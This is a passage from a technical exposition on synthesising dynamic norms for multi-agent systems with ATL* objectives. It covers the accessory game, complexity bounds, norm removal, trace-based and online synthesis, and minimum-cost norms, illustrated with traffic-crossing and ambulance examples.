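Alur and colleagues use the same pattern to rule out deadlock in a computer with several processors. Their formula requires that, at every step, each processor be able to eventually read and write a memory cell, whatever the other processors do. Because its quantifiers are nested, the formula does not fit Alechina and colleagues' definition of a strategic permission. It is still an ATL* objective, but nesting can make synthesis harder.

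The complete objective for the crossing is then

¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F crash ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨1⟩⟩F north ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F south ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F east ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F west)

The full traffic light satisfies it. It does not oblige any agent to cross, so the reward has to give the learner a reason to move.

When a designer adds another norm, its bans can only remove runs, so if no run contained a crash before, none will afterwards. Permissions, however, can fail, as they do when a second traffic light runs out of step with the first. Alechina and colleagues therefore suggest joining the old objectives to the new one with "and" before synthesising a further norm.

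### From a rule to an objective

For example, two users might share a printer under the rule "only one person may use the printer at a time, and everybody must be able to use it". A user who chooses "print" at one time step has the printer at the next. A designer can turn the rule into an objective in five steps.

1. Name the facts that matter. Here they are access₁ and access₂, which are true when user 1 or user 2 has the printer. The objective should describe results and leave the choice of bans to the norm.
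2. Separate what must never happen from what must stay possible. The first half of the rule is a prohibition and the second is a permission.
3. Write the prohibition for all agents together: ¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F(access₁ ∧ access₂).
4. For each permission, decide who must have the ability, against whom, and for how long. If each user must always be able to get the printer without the other's help, the formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨1⟩⟩F access₁ ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F access₂).
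5. Join the parts with "and", and add any earlier objectives that must remain true.

A norm that gives the users alternate turns meets this objective. Before looking for a norm, the designer can test the formula with a few questions:

- Is the objective already true without a norm? If so, it requires no bans. "Neither user can force a clash alone" would fail this test, since a clash requires both users to print.
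- Would banning everything except "noop" satisfy it? The prohibition alone would allow this, but the permissions do not.
- Does safety depend on a learner choosing well? ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬(access₁ ∧ access₂) is true without a norm because user 1 can avoid a clash by never printing, which a learner may not do.
- Does a permission survive if the other agents do nothing, or do whatever is most obstructive?
- Can an agent waste its turn and still get another?
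- Can any norm meet the objective? Suppose a user keeps the printer until they choose "release". If the norm cannot ban "noop", user 1 can hold the printer for ever, so no norm can meet both halves of the objective. The designer then has to add a time limit to the printer itself or accept a weaker permission.

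## Synthesising the norm from its objective

Once the objective is a formula, a designer can leave the search for the norm to an algorithm. Alechina and colleagues define the synthesis problem as determining, for a system G and an ATL* objective φ, whether there is a norm N such that φ is true of G ⊕ N, the system with N added. G may already have norms in force.

A norm may have any finite number of states, so trying norms one by one cannot show that none works. Alechina and colleagues instead treat the norm as an extra player in what they call the accessory game and look for a strategy for that player.

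### The accessory game

The game adds player 0, which represents the norm, to the agents of G. At every step, the agents choose actions as before, while player 0 chooses a banned set. At the crossing, no norm can ban "noop", so player 0 has four moves: it can ban "go" for agent 1, agent 2, both or neither.

To record bans in the world state, the construction adds one proposition for each action-agent pair. When player 0 plays {(go, 2)}, the transition function makes the proposition (go, 2) true in the next world state. The capability function then removes each agent's actions that are marked as banned in the current world state. Norms already in force work as they did in G.

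| | The crossing | Its accessory game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | agents 1 and 2 | agents 1 and 2, player 0 |
| Moves | go, noop | go, noop; four banned sets for player 0 |
| Propositions | north, south, east, west, crash | the same five, (go, 1), (go, 2) |
| What the designer looks for | a norm that makes φ true | a strategy for player 0 that makes φ true |

Player 0 has to keep its strategy while the agents choose theirs, so expressing the question requires the strategy contexts of ATL*sc. The designer replaces every ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in φ with ⟨·A·⟩ to get φ′, then adds player 0's quantifier in front to get ⟨·0·⟩φ′. A model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true of a given system, then evaluates this formula on the accessory game. If the formula is true, a norm exists. The program must also return player 0's strategy, because the designer needs it to know what to ban.

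The replacement is harmless if the objective has no quantifier inside another. In a nested objective it can change the meaning, because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ discards earlier strategies and ⟨·A·⟩ keeps them. Without a norm at the crossing, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(⟨⟨2⟩⟩X(west ∧ ¬crash) ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X east) is false, but its translation is true. A model checker could therefore return a norm that bans nothing, under which the original objective fails. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* solves this problem with the operator ⟩·Ag·⟨, which releases all the agents from their strategies. If the designer translates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ as ⟩·Ag·⟨⟨·A·⟩ and leaves player 0 out of Ag, the agents can choose again while the norm stays fixed.

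Player 0 also needs a limit on its moves. In the 2022 version of the game, it can halt the system by banning every action. The system then has no runs, so no run contains a crash, the objective ¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F crash is true, and player 0 wins. Including an action that no norm can ban prevents this.

### Reading the strategy back as a norm

A strategy for player 0 is a Mealy machine that outputs banned sets, so it is almost a norm, but its inputs differ. The strategy reads the accessory game's world state, which contains the previous banned set, and the states of any norms already in force. A norm reads only the original world state. Alechina and colleagues turn the strategy into a norm by storing the missing information in the norm's memory, so that each norm state consists of a strategy state, a state of the existing norm and the previous banned set.

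At the crossing, a two-state strategy and four banned sets give 2 × 4 = 8 norm states if no other norm is in force. A strategy that bans "go" for each agent in turn reaches only three of the eight, and two of these behave alike. Merging those two gives the two-state traffic light.

Three lemmas justify the method. Lemma 1 states that a strategy for player 0 and the corresponding norm allow the same runs, apart from the added propositions. Suppose a run were possible in the game but not under the norm. At the last step possible in both systems, the agents would face the same world state and the same bans, so they would have the same choices and the same possible next states. The run could therefore continue under the norm too, which contradicts the assumption.

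Lemma 2 extends this to runs in which some agents have fixed their strategies. Agents under a norm can see its state, whereas agents in the game can see the bans. An agent in the game can track the norm's state by running a copy of the norm in its memory, and an agent under the norm can work out the bans from the norm state and the world state. Lemma 3 then shows that a norm achieving φ exists exactly when ⟨·0·⟩φ′ holds in the accessory game.

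### A ban that takes effect too late

The published construction has a timing error. In the accessory game, a banned set that player 0 chooses at one step restricts the agents at the next step, but in the norm extracted from player 0's strategy, it restricts them immediately. The lemmas hold only if the two timings coincide.

The error changes the result for the crossing. The traffic light prevents every crash, but in the accessory game no ban is in effect at step 0, so both agents can go and crash before player 0's first move takes effect. A model checker would therefore wrongly report that no norm can prevent crashes. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* repeats the construction unchanged.

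An older game by Perelli avoids this fault by splitting each step into two phases. In the norm phase, player 0 sees the world state and chooses its bans while the agents do nothing. In the agents' phase, the agents choose among the remaining actions. The formula has to skip the extra steps, so "next" becomes "next next", and "until" applies only to every other step. The same split repairs the accessory game. It adds no strategy quantifiers, so it should not affect the complexity results.

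### Work and rest

Alechina and colleagues illustrate the method with the system of "work" and "rest" whose late ban the section on writing norms corrected by hand. Agent 2 can wait, which leads to rest, or ask, which leads to work. Agent 1 can only wait. The objective is

⟨⟨1⟩⟩G(work → X(rest ∧ X rest))

Agent 1 never has a choice, so player 0 has to make the formula true whatever agent 2 does. Two agents and two actions make four pairs, and so 16 sets of pairs that player 0 could ban. But agent 1 cannot ask anyway, and "wait" has to stay available to keep the system running, so player 0's only useful moves are to ban "ask" for agent 2 or to ban nothing.

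The game is small enough to solve by hand, with the two-phase timing. Player 0 needs to know only how many steps of rest the system still owes:

| Situation | Rest still owed | If agent 2 asks now | Player 0's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| "work" is true now | 2 steps | the objective fails | ban "ask" |
| "work" was true one step ago | 1 step | the objective fails | ban "ask" |
| any other | none | the system owes 2 steps | ban nothing |

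Player 0 can safely let agent 2 make a request when the system has no outstanding obligations, because it can still ban the next two requests in time. The current input shows whether "work" is true now, so the norm needs to store only whether it was true one step ago. Two norm states are therefore enough, and the strategy yields the same norm as the correction by hand.

Alechina and colleagues give a three-state norm whose ban comes late. This norm does not correspond to a winning strategy for player 0, so a correct model checker would not return it.

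With the original timing, player 0 would have to choose each ban before knowing whether agent 2 had just asked. Player 0 could still win, but only by banning "ask" after every step at which agent 2 was free to ask. If agent 2 had waited, it would lose its next chance to ask for no reason.

### How the problem grows

With m agents and b bannable actions for each, player 0 has 2^(m·b) moves.

| Agents | Bannable actions per agent | Moves for player 0 |
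|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 4 | about 10¹² |

The world state records the latest banned set, so the number of world states can grow by the same factor. Alechina and colleagues call the translation into the accessory game polynomial in the size of G. This is true of the propositions, because the game adds only one per action-agent pair, but not of a full list of player 0's moves. With a single agent and 20 bannable actions, player 0 has more than a million moves.

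The designer can shorten the list of moves. Perelli fixes in advance which commands a norm may deactivate, so the number of moves depends on the number of these commands and not on everything the agents can do. Capping the cost of a banned set also removes moves.

The objective has an even larger effect on the running time. It depends on how often the formula switches between strategies that someone chooses to make it true and strategies that someone chooses to make it false. This number, h, is the alternation number. Synthesis takes at most (h + 1)-fold exponential time if the objective begins with an existential quantifier such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, and (h + 2)-fold if it begins with a universal one such as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩, because putting ⟨·0·⟩ in front then adds a switch. For permissions and prohibitions this gives:

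| Objective | Who chooses, in order | Time at most |
|---|---|---|
| Permission ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | player 0 and group A; then the other agents | double exponential |
| Prohibition ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ | player 0; then group A; then the other agents | triple exponential |
| Prohibition naming every agent, ¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ | player 0; then all the agents | double exponential |

A double exponential has the form 2^(2^n), and a triple exponential has the form 2^(2^(2^n)). For n = 3, the double exponential is 256 and the triple exponential is about 10⁷⁷.

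To protect agents that are still learning, a norm must satisfy ¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F crash. The coalition in this formula includes every agent, so the lower bound applies. Keeping the task possible raises the complexity, because the complete objective for the crossing requires that each agent be able to cross from every point of every run. Player 0 chooses first, then all the agents, then the agent that wants to cross, then its opponent. Counting these choices in the same way gives a quadruple-exponential bound.

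These are upper limits on the worst case. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can do better in general, but they leave the proof to future work. The limits are also a poor guide to a system as small as the crossing, where the designer can try small machines. A two-state norm that ignores its input has one of four banned sets and one of two successors for each state, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 such machines, including the traffic light. If the norm may also react to the agents' positions, there are about 17 million. The designer can check each machine against the complete objective with a model checker such as MOCHA, which handles formulas where a single temporal operator follows every strategy quantifier. A machine that passes is a correct norm, but if none passes, the designer knows only that no norm of that size works.

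### What exists in software

No public program appears to synthesise Mealy-machine norms from ATL* objectives. Perelli lists a solver as future work, and neither Alechina and colleagues nor *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* reports an implementation. The known results about the accessory game are all theorems, and nobody seems to have measured how large a system the method can handle.

Simpler norms or objectives make the problem easier. Huang and colleagues proved that synthesising dynamic norms takes single exponential time when the objectives are in CTL, a logic that can express what happens on all runs or on some run but cannot mention groups of agents. The problem is NP-complete for static norms and objectives in ATL, the restricted form of ATL* in which each quantifier comes with one temporal operator. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues credit this result to van der Hoek, Roberts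 and Wooldridge in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2022).

Solvers that engineers already use for other problems can also synthesise static norms. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) compute laws without memory by translating the meaning of ATL formulas into constraints for integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Their problem is harder than the one Alechina and colleagues address, because only the agents know what each restriction costs them and they may lie about it.

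A designer can get round that limit by putting the memory into the world state. At the crossing, a proposition that flips at every step is enough, like the colour of a physical traffic light. The designer has to guess how much memory the norm needs and how that memory should change, and the solver fills in only the bans. This may be the most practical route at present for a designer who suspects that taking turns will work, but it is little help to one who has no idea what the norm should remember. With a single learner and a pure safety property, a designer can solve a much simpler safety game instead.

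### Removing norms

A designer cannot meet every new objective by adding norms. If a 20 mph limit applies to everyone and the designer now wants to let ambulances go faster, another norm will not help, because norms only add bans. The designer has to remove the speed limit and can then synthesise a narrower one.

Alechina and colleagues define norm removal as finding a set of existing norms whose removal makes the objective true. With k norms there are 2^k sets to try, and a model checker can test each one. At the crossing where two traffic lights run out of step and nobody ever moves, there are four sets to try. Removing neither light leaves both agents stuck, removing both allows a crash, and removing either one alone meets the complete objective.

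Twenty norms give more than a million possible sets. Removal is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, so double exponential time is enough, and no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Even with no norms to remove, the designer would still have to check an ATL* formula, and checking it is already 2EXPTIME-complete.

Starting with the strictest norm and removing bans until the objective is true can fail, because removing a ban may let agents violate a prohibition or may destroy a permission. For example, if the designer lifts the ban on parking in ambulance i's place, the ambulance loses its guaranteed access even though its own allowed set is unchanged.

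*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2025) proposes LAMB, a logic for changes of this sort. LAMB extends ATL so that a formula can describe modifications to the system, including normative updates, and their effects on what the agents can do.

### Norms for agents with goals

The accessory game requires no assumptions about what the agents want. Perelli instead gives each agent an LTL goal and looks for norms that affect the system's Nash equilibria.

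In the paper's example, two agents share files through a server. Each can upload a bit at any step, and the other agent downloads it one step later. Each wants to download infinitely often. The designer wants the agents never to download at the same time, to avoid overloading the system. If both agents upload at every step, they are in equilibrium because both reach their goals, but they always download at the same time. A norm that blocks agent 1's uploads at odd steps and agent 2's at even steps prevents simultaneous downloads on every run, and therefore in every equilibrium.

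The norm does not make the agents share anything. If neither agent ever uploads, neither can get a download by changing its own behaviour, so never uploading is also an equilibrium, with or without the norm. The designer's formula is true in that equilibrium because nothing happens. Like an objective for a shield, an objective about equilibria must require that the task gets done.

Deciding whether a norm can create at least one equilibrium that satisfies the designer's formula is 2EXPTIME-complete. Making every equilibrium satisfy it takes at most triple exponential time. Both problems drop to PSPACE-complete if the norm may ban any command. The designer can then pick one run that satisfies the formula and ban everything that departs from it. This leaves each agent with only one possible strategy, so the result is an equilibrium because nobody can deviate, but a learning agent has nothing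 to learn.

Results about equilibria are also weaker when the agents are learners, because they describe agents that have settled on their strategies, and a learner in training hasn't. The file-sharing norm is safe for learners because it prevents simultaneous downloads on all runs, whereas a norm that only creates a good equilibrium gives no such protection.

### Synthesis from recorded runs

All these methods need a model of the system. A designer without one may still have records of how the agents behaved, called traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues take traces labelled good or bad and look for a conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

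Their example is a steep stretch of road with a blind corner, where heavy lorries sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom. The traces record whether a vehicle is on the stretch, whether it is a heavy lorry and whether it is going faster than 15 mph. The three good traces show a lorry taking the stretch slowly, a lighter vehicle taking it fast, and a lorry going fast elsewhere. In both bad traces, a lorry enters the stretch slowly and then speeds up. A norm that fits all five traces forbids heavy lorries from exceeding 15 mph while they are on the stretch.

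Other norms fit the same traces. One comes into force only when a lorry is on the stretch at low speed, and forbids it to speed up. This norm classifies all five traces correctly because none contains a lorry that is already speeding when it enters, but it would permit such a lorry. An exploring learner would probably try entering at high speed eventually.

Some sets of traces have no solution. For example, if s₁, s₂ and s₃ are states, no set of conditional norms can separate a good trace s₁, s₂, s₃ from a bad trace s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃, because repeating a state doesn't change which of these norms a trace violates.

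Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a single prohibition or obligation that fits the traces is NP-complete. The proof encodes a puzzle in propositional logic as a set of traces. Each variable becomes a pair of states, and the traces force exactly one of them into the norm's deadline (or, for an obligation, into what the norm requires), which determines whether the variable is true or false. Finding a set of norms is also NP-complete. If any set fits, there is one with no more norms than there are bad traces, because one norm is enough to exclude each bad trace. Changing an existing norm as little as possible, which may be useful if people have already accepted it, is also NP-complete.

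NP-complete problems are far easier than double exponential ones, but the easier method gives the designer weaker guarantees. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that their method cannot produce provably correct revisions because it has no model of how the norms cause the outcomes. It also learns from bad traces, so a failure, such as a driver hitting the barrier, has to happen first.

### Synthesis while the system runs

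*On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, presents IRON, a program that creates norms while the agents are running. A central authority watches the system, and when it detects a conflict, such as a collision, it creates a norm to prevent similar conflicts. IRON needs no model and no list of possible states.

Each norm pairs a condition on what an agent can see locally with an action the agent must, may or must not take. At a road junction, for example, a car must not go if there is another car on its left and nothing in front or on its right. IRON merges similar norms when it has enough evidence. It combines separate norms about giving way to ambulances, police cars and fire engines into one norm about emergency vehicles, and it can undo the merger if the general norm performs badly.

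IRON judges a norm by two ratios. Effectiveness is how often no conflict followed when agents obeyed the norm, and necessity is how often a conflict followed when they violated it. In simulations, Morales and colleagues found that IRON reached stable sets of norms even when agents could violate norms in up to half of their decisions. These sets contained 30 to 70 per cent fewer norms than those of an earlier method. The results are experimental, and no theorem guarantees that the final set prevents every conflict.

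IRON's norms are soft constraints that agents are free to break, and IRON measures a norm's necessity by what happens when they do. If a shield made violations impossible, IRON could not distinguish necessary norms from superfluous ones. A designer could still run IRON in a simulator, where collisions are harmless, and regiment the resulting norms afterwards. Their conditions refer only to the current situation, so they would work as static norms. If a model became available, a model checker could test them before the designer regimented them.

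## Choosing the least costly norm

A synthesis algorithm returns one norm that meets the objective, but usually many norms do. If the only requirement at the crossing is that no crash is possible, then a traffic light, a permanent ban on "go" for agent 2 and a permanent ban on "go" for both agents all qualify. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* lets the designer assign a cost to each ban and look for a norm with the lowest cost, and its results on cost are all theorems.

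### What a ban costs

A cost function assigns a natural number, cost(a, j), to each pair of an action a and an agent j. The number can represent the expense of enforcing a ban on the action or what the agent loses by obeying it. The system's operator pays for enforcement, and the expense varies with the action. For example, controlling entry to an open-air concert may cost more than controlling entry to a metro station. Losses vary between agents, since a smoking ban burdens smokers but not non-smokers. The definition also allows a mixture of the two, but the designer then has to decide how much inconvenience to an agent equals one unit of the operator's money.

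In the paper's example, agent 1 at the crossing is an ambulance. Banning "go" costs 100 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2.

These costs are static, so stopping the ambulance costs 100 whether or not it has a patient on board. The paper leaves costs that vary by state to future work. A designer can partly work around this by splitting the action into "go on call" and "go off call", with costs of 100 and 1, and having the capability function allow only one of them in each world state. The norm then needs to ban only the action the agent could perform, and incurs only that action's cost.

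An enforcer's main expense may also be equipment. A barrier across a road costs about the same to install whether it closes twice a day or twice a minute. Perelli models this as a one-off cost for each command, after which the norm can ban that command any number of times. Perelli's procedure goes through the sets of commands in order of total cost, starting with the cheapest, and tries to synthesise a norm that bans only commands in that set. It stops at the first success. The worst-case complexity classes are the same as for synthesis without costs.

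### From single bans to banned sets

A norm can ban several action-agent pairs at the same step, so the designer also needs a cost for a whole banned set X. The paper suggests three rules:

| Rule | Cost of X | Purpose | Banning "go" for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | the costs of all pairs in X, added up | to count every ban | 101 |
| Per agent | the highest total for any one agent | to avoid loading all the costs onto a few agents | 100 |
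| Maximum | the cost of the most expensive pair in X | to compare rules such as quarantines, which apply to large numbers of agents | 100 |

The paper's formula for the second rule contains a slip. It adds up the costs for each action and takes the maximum over actions, which defeats the rule's stated purpose. Suppose every ban costs 1. The printed formula gives 1 for a norm that bans one agent from three different actions, and 3 for a norm that bans three agents from the same action. Adding up the costs for each agent and taking the maximum over agents gives 3 and 1, as the purpose requires.

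Under the maximum rule, a norm that stops the ambulance can also stop agent 2 at the same step without raising the cost, so a minimum-cost norm may include bans that achieve nothing. Each extra ban with a positive cost would raise the set's cost under the sum.

### Cheap norms and permissive norms

If every ban costs 1 and costs add up, a minimum-cost norm bans as few actions as the objective allows. The paper calls such a norm "maximally permissive", a property that a shield should also have.

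An older definition compares runs instead of counting bans. It ranks one norm as more permissive than another if the first allows every run the second allows, plus others. By this definition there may be no most permissive norm. At the crossing, permanently banning "go" for agent 1 prevents every crash, and so does permanently banning it for agent 2, but neither norm allows every run the other allows. A norm that allowed the runs of both would have to let both agents "go" at the first step, and they could crash.

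*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem by attaching a penalty to every move that a controller blocks. The most permissive strategy is the one with the lowest average penalty per step. The games have two players, a controller and its environment, and the controller may keep several moves open instead of choosing one, which makes it close to a shield for a single learner. Bouyer and colleagues prove that a most permissive winning strategy exists. Deciding whether some winning strategy has a penalty below a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, far below the double exponential time of norm synthesis. However, the designer must first translate the objective into a condition on the states of the game.

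### The most expensive step

The simpler of the paper's two measures for a whole norm is its maximum single-step cost:

max { cost(illegal(q, π)) : q ∈ Nrm, π ∈ 2^AP }

This is the highest cost of any banned set that the machine can output. The maximum covers every combination of norm state and input, even those that no run can reach. A designer who writes a machine by hand should therefore leave the banned set empty for these unreachable combinations.

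If every ban costs 1, the traffic light has a single-step cost of 1. No norm with a lower cost gives agent 1 a strategy for crossing safely forever, because a norm of cost 0 bans nothing. With the ambulance's costs, the traffic light costs 100, while half a traffic light, which bans only agent 2, still costs 1.

To find out whether any norm of cost at most m meets the objective, the designer goes back to the accessory game, in which player 0 stands for the norm, and deletes every move of player 0 that costs more than m. Under the sum rule, the crossing leaves player 0 these moves:

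| Cap m | Player 0 may ban "go" for |
|---|---|
| 0 | nobody |
| 1 to 99 | nobody, or agent 2 |
| 100 | nobody, agent 1, or agent 2 |
| 101 | nobody, agent 1, agent 2, or both |

A strategy for player 0 in the capped game corresponds to a norm that respects the cap. The game is no larger than before, and the formula is the same, so it has the same number of switches between quantifiers. According to the paper, a cap therefore leaves the complexity bounds of synthesis unchanged.

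Finding the lowest workable cap takes several such checks. If adding a ban never lowers the cost, no banned set can cost more than M, the cost of banning everything except "noop". Binary search between 0 and M then finds this cap in about log₂ M checks, provided the objective is achievable.

At the crossing M is 101, so seven rounds suffice. For the complete objective, under which no crash is possible and both agents can always cross again, the search tries caps of 50, 76, 89, 95, 98, 100 and 99, and succeeds only at 100. The minimum cost is 100 because the norm has to stop the ambulance whenever agent 2 has a turn. Only four costs are possible here (0, 1, 100 and 101), so searching that list instead would take just two rounds. The difference could matter because each round is a complete synthesis problem.

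Adding bans can also lower a norm's cost. For example, closing a station to everybody may cost less than turning away particular passengers. For such cost functions, the paper lists the costs of all possible banned sets and tries them in increasing order. Binary search over the sorted list would also work, because raising the cost cap never removes any of player 0's moves.

The single-step cost does not depend on how often a norm imposes its bans. A norm that stops the ambulance once an hour and a norm that stops it permanently both cost 100. A norm that costs 100 at one step can also ban agent 2 needlessly at any other step without raising its single-step cost.

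### The average step

In the paper's example, a short lockdown during a pandemic has a high single-step cost but a low average cost. Suppose a two-week lockdown every year costs 50 a day while it lasts, and a permanent mask rule costs 2 a day. Averaged over the year, the lockdown costs about 1.9 a day (14 × 50 / 365), slightly less than the mask rule.

For a run with costs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the paper defines the average as the mean payoff:

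mp(r) = lim inf (1/n)(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) as n → ∞

The limit inferior is necessary because the averages of some runs never converge. If a run ends in a repeating loop, its mean payoff is the average cost over the loop.

One norm can produce runs with different averages, so the definition also has to say which run counts. For an objective ⟨·A·⟩ψ, where ψ contains no strategy quantifiers, the average cost of a norm N is

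cost_mp(N, ⟨·A·⟩ψ) = inf_σ sup_r mp(cost(r))

Here σ ranges over the strategies with which group A achieves ψ, and r over the runs that are possible when A follows σ. The agents in A achieve their goal while keeping the norm's cost as low as they can, and the other agents make that cost as high as they can.

The measure thus assumes that the agents in A help to keep the norm's cost low, which a learner may have no reason to do. In a variant of the crossing, the agents start in the north and the east and crash only if both go while they are in those positions. The paper proposes to ban "go" for agent 2 at the start and ban nothing afterwards. This norm is insufficient if the agents can return to their starting positions, because agent 1 could then never safely leave the north while agent 2 waited in the east. The norm has to repeat the ban whenever both agents are back in those positions.

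Suppose each ban costs 1. If agent 1 goes at every step and agent 2 stays in the east, the norm bans "go" at every second step and the average cost is 0.5. But agent 1 can also sit in the south between quick trips to the north, and the longer it sits there, the closer the average gets to 0. The formula therefore gives this norm an average cost of 0. A learner rewarded for each crossing would rather cross at every step.

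### Why there may be no cheapest norm

There may be no norm with the lowest average cost. At the original crossing, suppose the objective is that agent 1 has a strategy to keep crossing forever without a crash. A norm with n states can ban "go" for agent 2 only once every n steps. Agent 1 can then go when agent 2 cannot and wait otherwise. Each ban costs 1, so the norm's average cost is 1/n. This is 0.5 for n = 2 and falls with every extra state.

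But no finite norm reaches a cost of 0. Suppose a norm has n states and agent 2 never moves. Agent 1 can go safely only at a step when the norm bans "go" for agent 2. If n steps pass without such a ban, neither agent has moved, so the machine has received the same input throughout and must have returned to an earlier state. It then repeats that loop without bans, and agent 1 can never cross safely again. The norm must therefore ban "go" for agent 2 at least once in every n steps, so its cost is at least 1/n.

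The paper proves its theorem with a smaller game. The objective is for a proposition p to be true infinitely often, but one agent can always keep p false unless the norm bans one of that agent's actions. For every n, some norm with n states achieves the objective at an average cost of 1/n, but no finite norm achieves it at an average cost of 0.

With unlimited memory, a norm could reach an average of 0. For example, banning "go" for agent 2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would impose only 11 bans in the first 1,024 steps, and the average would keep falling. No Mealy machine can implement this norm, because it requires counting without limit.

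Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, studied the kind of game that underlies this result. Each position has a reward and a number called its priority. A player receives the long-run average reward only if the lowest priority that recurs forever is even. Designers can translate any LTL formula into such a parity condition. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that optimal strategies exist but may need infinite memory. In their example, a player earns 10 at every step of one loop but must keep leaving it to visit a position worth 2. The player can bring the average to 10 by staying in the loop for longer and longer stretches. A player with finite memory always averages less than 10.

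A designer can still get as close to the optimum as desired. A norm is ε-optimal if its average cost is at most ε above that of any other norm that meets the objective. By the paper's theorem, if some norm achieves an objective ⟨·A·⟩ψ, with ψ purely temporal, then a finite ε-optimal norm exists for every ε > 0. At the crossing, the norm with 100 states is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01.

The proof combines the accessory game with an automaton for ψ to form a mean-payoff parity game in which player 0 and group A play together against everyone else. To show that finite memory is enough, the paper relies on a lemma of Chatterjee and colleagues, but the strategy in that lemma counts through ever longer rounds and so needs infinite memory. The gap looks easy to close, because a player can stop lengthening the rounds once they are long enough and lose at most ε. Chatterjee and Doyen (2012) provide another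 way to close it in *Energy Parity Games*. They prove that finite memory, possibly exponential, is enough in games where a running balance must never run out, and that these games are polynomially equivalent to mean-payoff parity games.

### What a cheap norm sacrifices

The norm with 100 states is an odd choice when agent 1 is an ambulance. It never bans "go" for agent 1, so it avoids the cost of 100. But agent 1 can go safely only once in 100 steps, because agent 2 may also go at the other 99. The cost function counts only bans, so it adds nothing for the steps agent 1 spends waiting to stay safe.

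Lower-cost norms are also more dangerous for learners, because the objective requires only that agent 1 be able to avoid crashes. Under half a traffic light, two agents that choose at random have about a 76 per cent chance of crashing within ten steps. If the norm bans "go" for agent 2 only once in ten steps, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92 per cent.

Suppose the designer now requires that no joint behaviour lead to a crash. The norm must then ban "go" for at least one agent at every step. The least costly norm always bans it for agent 2, at a cost of 1 per step by either measure. Agent 1 can then cross at any step, but agent 2 can never move.

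If agent 2 must also always be able to cross again, the norm has to stop the ambulance from time to time. Giving agent 2 one turn in every n steps costs 100 at that step and 1 at each of the other n − 1 steps, so the average cost per step is (100 + n − 1)/n, or 1 + 99/n.

| Steps in a cycle, n | Agent 1 only needs a safe strategy; the norm bans agent 2 once per cycle | No crash is possible and both can cross; agent 2 gets one turn per cycle |
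|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

In the last column, the norm for n = 2 is the full traffic light. Longer cycles bring the cost closer to 1, but no finite norm reaches it. If nobody moves, a norm with n states has to give agent 2 a turn at least once every n steps, or the norm will loop forever and agent 2 will never get a turn.

This objective joins several formulas and nests one strategy quantifier inside another, so it does not have the form ⟨·A·⟩ψ. The paper's definition of average cost and its theorem on ε-optimal norms therefore do not cover it. The cost figures are still well defined because these norms ignore their input and have the same cost on every run.

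Minimising cost yields a norm that does only what the objective requires. If the objective has no requirement concerning agent 2, the least costly safe norm bans that agent permanently. Requiring that agent 2 "eventually" gets a turn rules out the ban, but lower-cost norms then make the agent wait longer.

### Protecting the agent that pays

The most direct repair is to put a deadline in the objective. The following formula requires that agent 2, whenever it is in the east, be able to reach the west within two steps:

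⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(east → ⟨⟨2⟩⟩(X west ∨ X X west))

With a matching formula for the way back, agent 2 gets a turn at least every second step, and the lowest cost of a safe norm is 50.5. If the deadline is ten steps, the lowest cost is 10.9.

In both cases a least costly norm exists, because a deadline turns an "eventually" requirement into a safety property. For objectives of the form ⟨·A·⟩ψ, the designer can remove the losing positions from the game and then has only the average cost to minimise. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that games where the only objective is to optimise an average have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

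*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* mentions a stricter fairness rule, under which an agent that was previously banned from an action should now be able to perform it. If the designer applies this rule from each step to the next, a safe norm at the crossing has to alternate between the agents, as a traffic light does.

Changing how costs add up is less reliable. Even the per-agent rule applies to each step separately. If every ban costs 1, the traffic light and the permanent ban on agent 2 both cost 1 at every step under all three rules. To tell them apart, the designer has to average each agent's costs over the whole run and then take the highest average. The permanent ban then scores 1 and the traffic light 0.5.

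With the ambulance's costs, however, this measure barely helps agent 2. If agent 2 gets one turn in every n steps, the average cost is 100/n for agent 1 and (n − 1)/n for agent 2. The higher of the two is lowest at n = 101, where both are about 0.99. Agent 2 is then no longer stuck for ever, but it moves only once every 101 steps. The theorems on average cost do not cover this measure.

Costs that rise with waiting would work better. Suppose the first ban on agent 2 in a row costs 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Giving agent 2 one turn every n steps then costs an average of (n − 1)/2 + 100/n per step. This is lowest at n = 14, at about 13.6, and making agent 2 wait longer than that raises the average cost. However, the paper does not cover costs that change in this way.

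A designer can also cap the burden on each agent. Perelli's energy norms suggest how, although Perelli uses them to limit the energy that a norm consumes. A generator adds c units to a battery at every step, and the battery holds at most c_max. If the battery holds l units, the norm may choose only bans that use fewer than l. If they use e units, the next level is

l′ = min(c_max, l + c − e)

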